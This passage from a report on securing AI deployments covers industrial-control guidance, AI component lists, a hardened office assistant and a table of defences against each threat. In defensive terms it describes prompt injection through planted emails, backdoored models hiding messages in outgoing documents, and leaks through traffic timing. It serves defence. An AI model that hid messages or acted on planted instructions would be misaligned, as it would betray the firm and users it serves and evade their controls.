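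The agencies' example is a system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail. It needs years of sensor readings and maintenance records, but it doesn't need to control the generator. The plant can send readings to a storage area outside the control network, where staff can check what has passed through. The AI system reads copies from there and recommends maintenance, and an engineer decides what to do. If data has to reach an office network, the agencies recommend a one-way transfer.

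This arrangement stops a hijacked AI system from sending commands to the plant, but it doesn't keep the plant's data secret from whoever runs the AI system. The agencies warn that pressure, temperature and flow readings can reveal what an organisation is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain them. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to attackers for years. An operator worried about spying should send only the readings or summaries the task needs, or run the AI system on its own premises.

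The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also want operators to be able to return to manual or conventional control if the AI system fails. These precautions slow decisions and require staff who can still run the plant manually. The guidance is voluntary, so each operator decides whether to accept these drawbacks.

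### Lists of components

The House committees proposed a bill of materials for AI products. A useful one would name the model, its version, who trained it, any later fine-tuning, where it runs and which other companies receive data from it. CISA advises operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials and for details of where their models run. CISA's minimum contents for a software bill of materials are the same for AI products as for other software, though a G7 working group has discussed adding more.

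A list helps when someone discovers a backdoor in a model and hundreds of firms need to know whether they use it, though it blocks nothing by itself. Without a list, a firm may not know that a product it bought contains a particular model, as happened to Cursor's customers. Including a hash of the weights file would let a buyer check that the vendor had supplied the named version.

Vendors have to keep the list current and may not want competitors to see it. A dishonest vendor could leave something out. Even an accurate list can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has found, because the vendor may know the model's name and history without knowing what its weights will do.

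### The office assistant rebuilt

The meeting-room assistant can keep most of its functions under these limits. The firm runs an open-weight model on its own server and fits the microphone with a switch so that staff can turn it on for meetings. A local program transcribes the recording and labels the transcript with the attendees' names. One copy of the model plans each task from the user's request alone. A second copy, which has no tools, reads the transcripts, emails and web pages.

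For each task, the software opens only the files that the task needs and the user is allowed to read. A filter restricts outgoing connections, and the chat window does not load external images. The assistant asks the user before sending a message unless the labels allow every recipient to read its contents. Notes and logs stay on the server under the same labels as the meetings they came from.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a client the action points from Tuesday's meeting. If the client attended, the assistant sends the message without asking. If not, the user has to decide whether to send it, and might overlook an action point about redundancies. Users are more likely to miss such details when the assistant asks for approval often. If it asks 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 25 working days, after approving roughly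 a thousand harmless ones. Willison worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

The rebuilt assistant no longer sends prompts to the model's maker, and a planted email can't make its planner add an upload. Several leaks remain:

- Users can approve the wrong message, and people who receive information legitimately can pass it on.
- A search company learns what staff search for. A user who asks about redundancy rules for 40 people has revealed something without the assistant opening a file.
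- The assistant can infer a sensitive fact from files that its user may read.
- An outside observer can learn something from which permitted actions the assistant takes, or from the size and timing of its traffic.
- A backdoored model can hide a message in the wording of a document that the firm sends out.
- An intruder with full control of the server can read the files and switch off the checks.
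- The computer still gives off radio signals, heat and sound.

Most firms would benefit most from reducing approval mistakes and securing the server. They can also start with file permissions, a filter on outgoing data and a microphone switch, which are easier to adopt because they need no new kind of AI system. A CaMeL-style planner would require them to rebuild the assistant and accept that it will fail at some tasks.

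### Measures against each threat

| Measure | The maker | An outsider | Hidden behaviour in the weights | Channels the system finds itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Reduces what a hosted service receives | Reduces what a hijacked assistant can read | Reduces what a backdoored model can read | Leaves less to send through any channel |
| Egress filtering | Blocks unapproved telemetry, but not prompts to an approved service | Blocks direct uploads, but not those through approved sites | Blocks uploads to unapproved addresses | Blocks ordinary network routes, but not signals in permitted traffic |
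| Running the model on one's own servers | Keeps prompts from the maker | Little effect, and the firm must fix flaws itself | No effect without other limits | No effect without other limits |
| Confidential computing | Keeps data from the host, if the approved software is honest | Protects against intruders on the host, but not prompt injection | No effect | Little effect |
| Information-flow control | Little effect on a hosted model | Strong against prompt injection | Partial, if rules cover who may read each file | Partial, but misses timing and some choices of action |
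| Separate network for robots | Blocks telemetry if the maker's servers are not approved | Protects office computers, but not the robot's Bluetooth | Limits where the robot can send data | Limits network routes, but not direct radio links |
| Hardware switch on a sensor | Stops that sensor while off | Stops that sensor while off | Stops that sensor while off | Stops that sensor while off, but leaves others running |
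| Read-only, outward connection from industrial plant | Does not keep the exported data from the AI system's host | Blocks commands to the plant through the AI system | Blocks harmful commands, but not leaks of exported data | Blocks the network route back into the plant |
| Component list | Identifies whose model is in a product | Helps find products with known flaws | Helps find affected products after a discovery | No effect |
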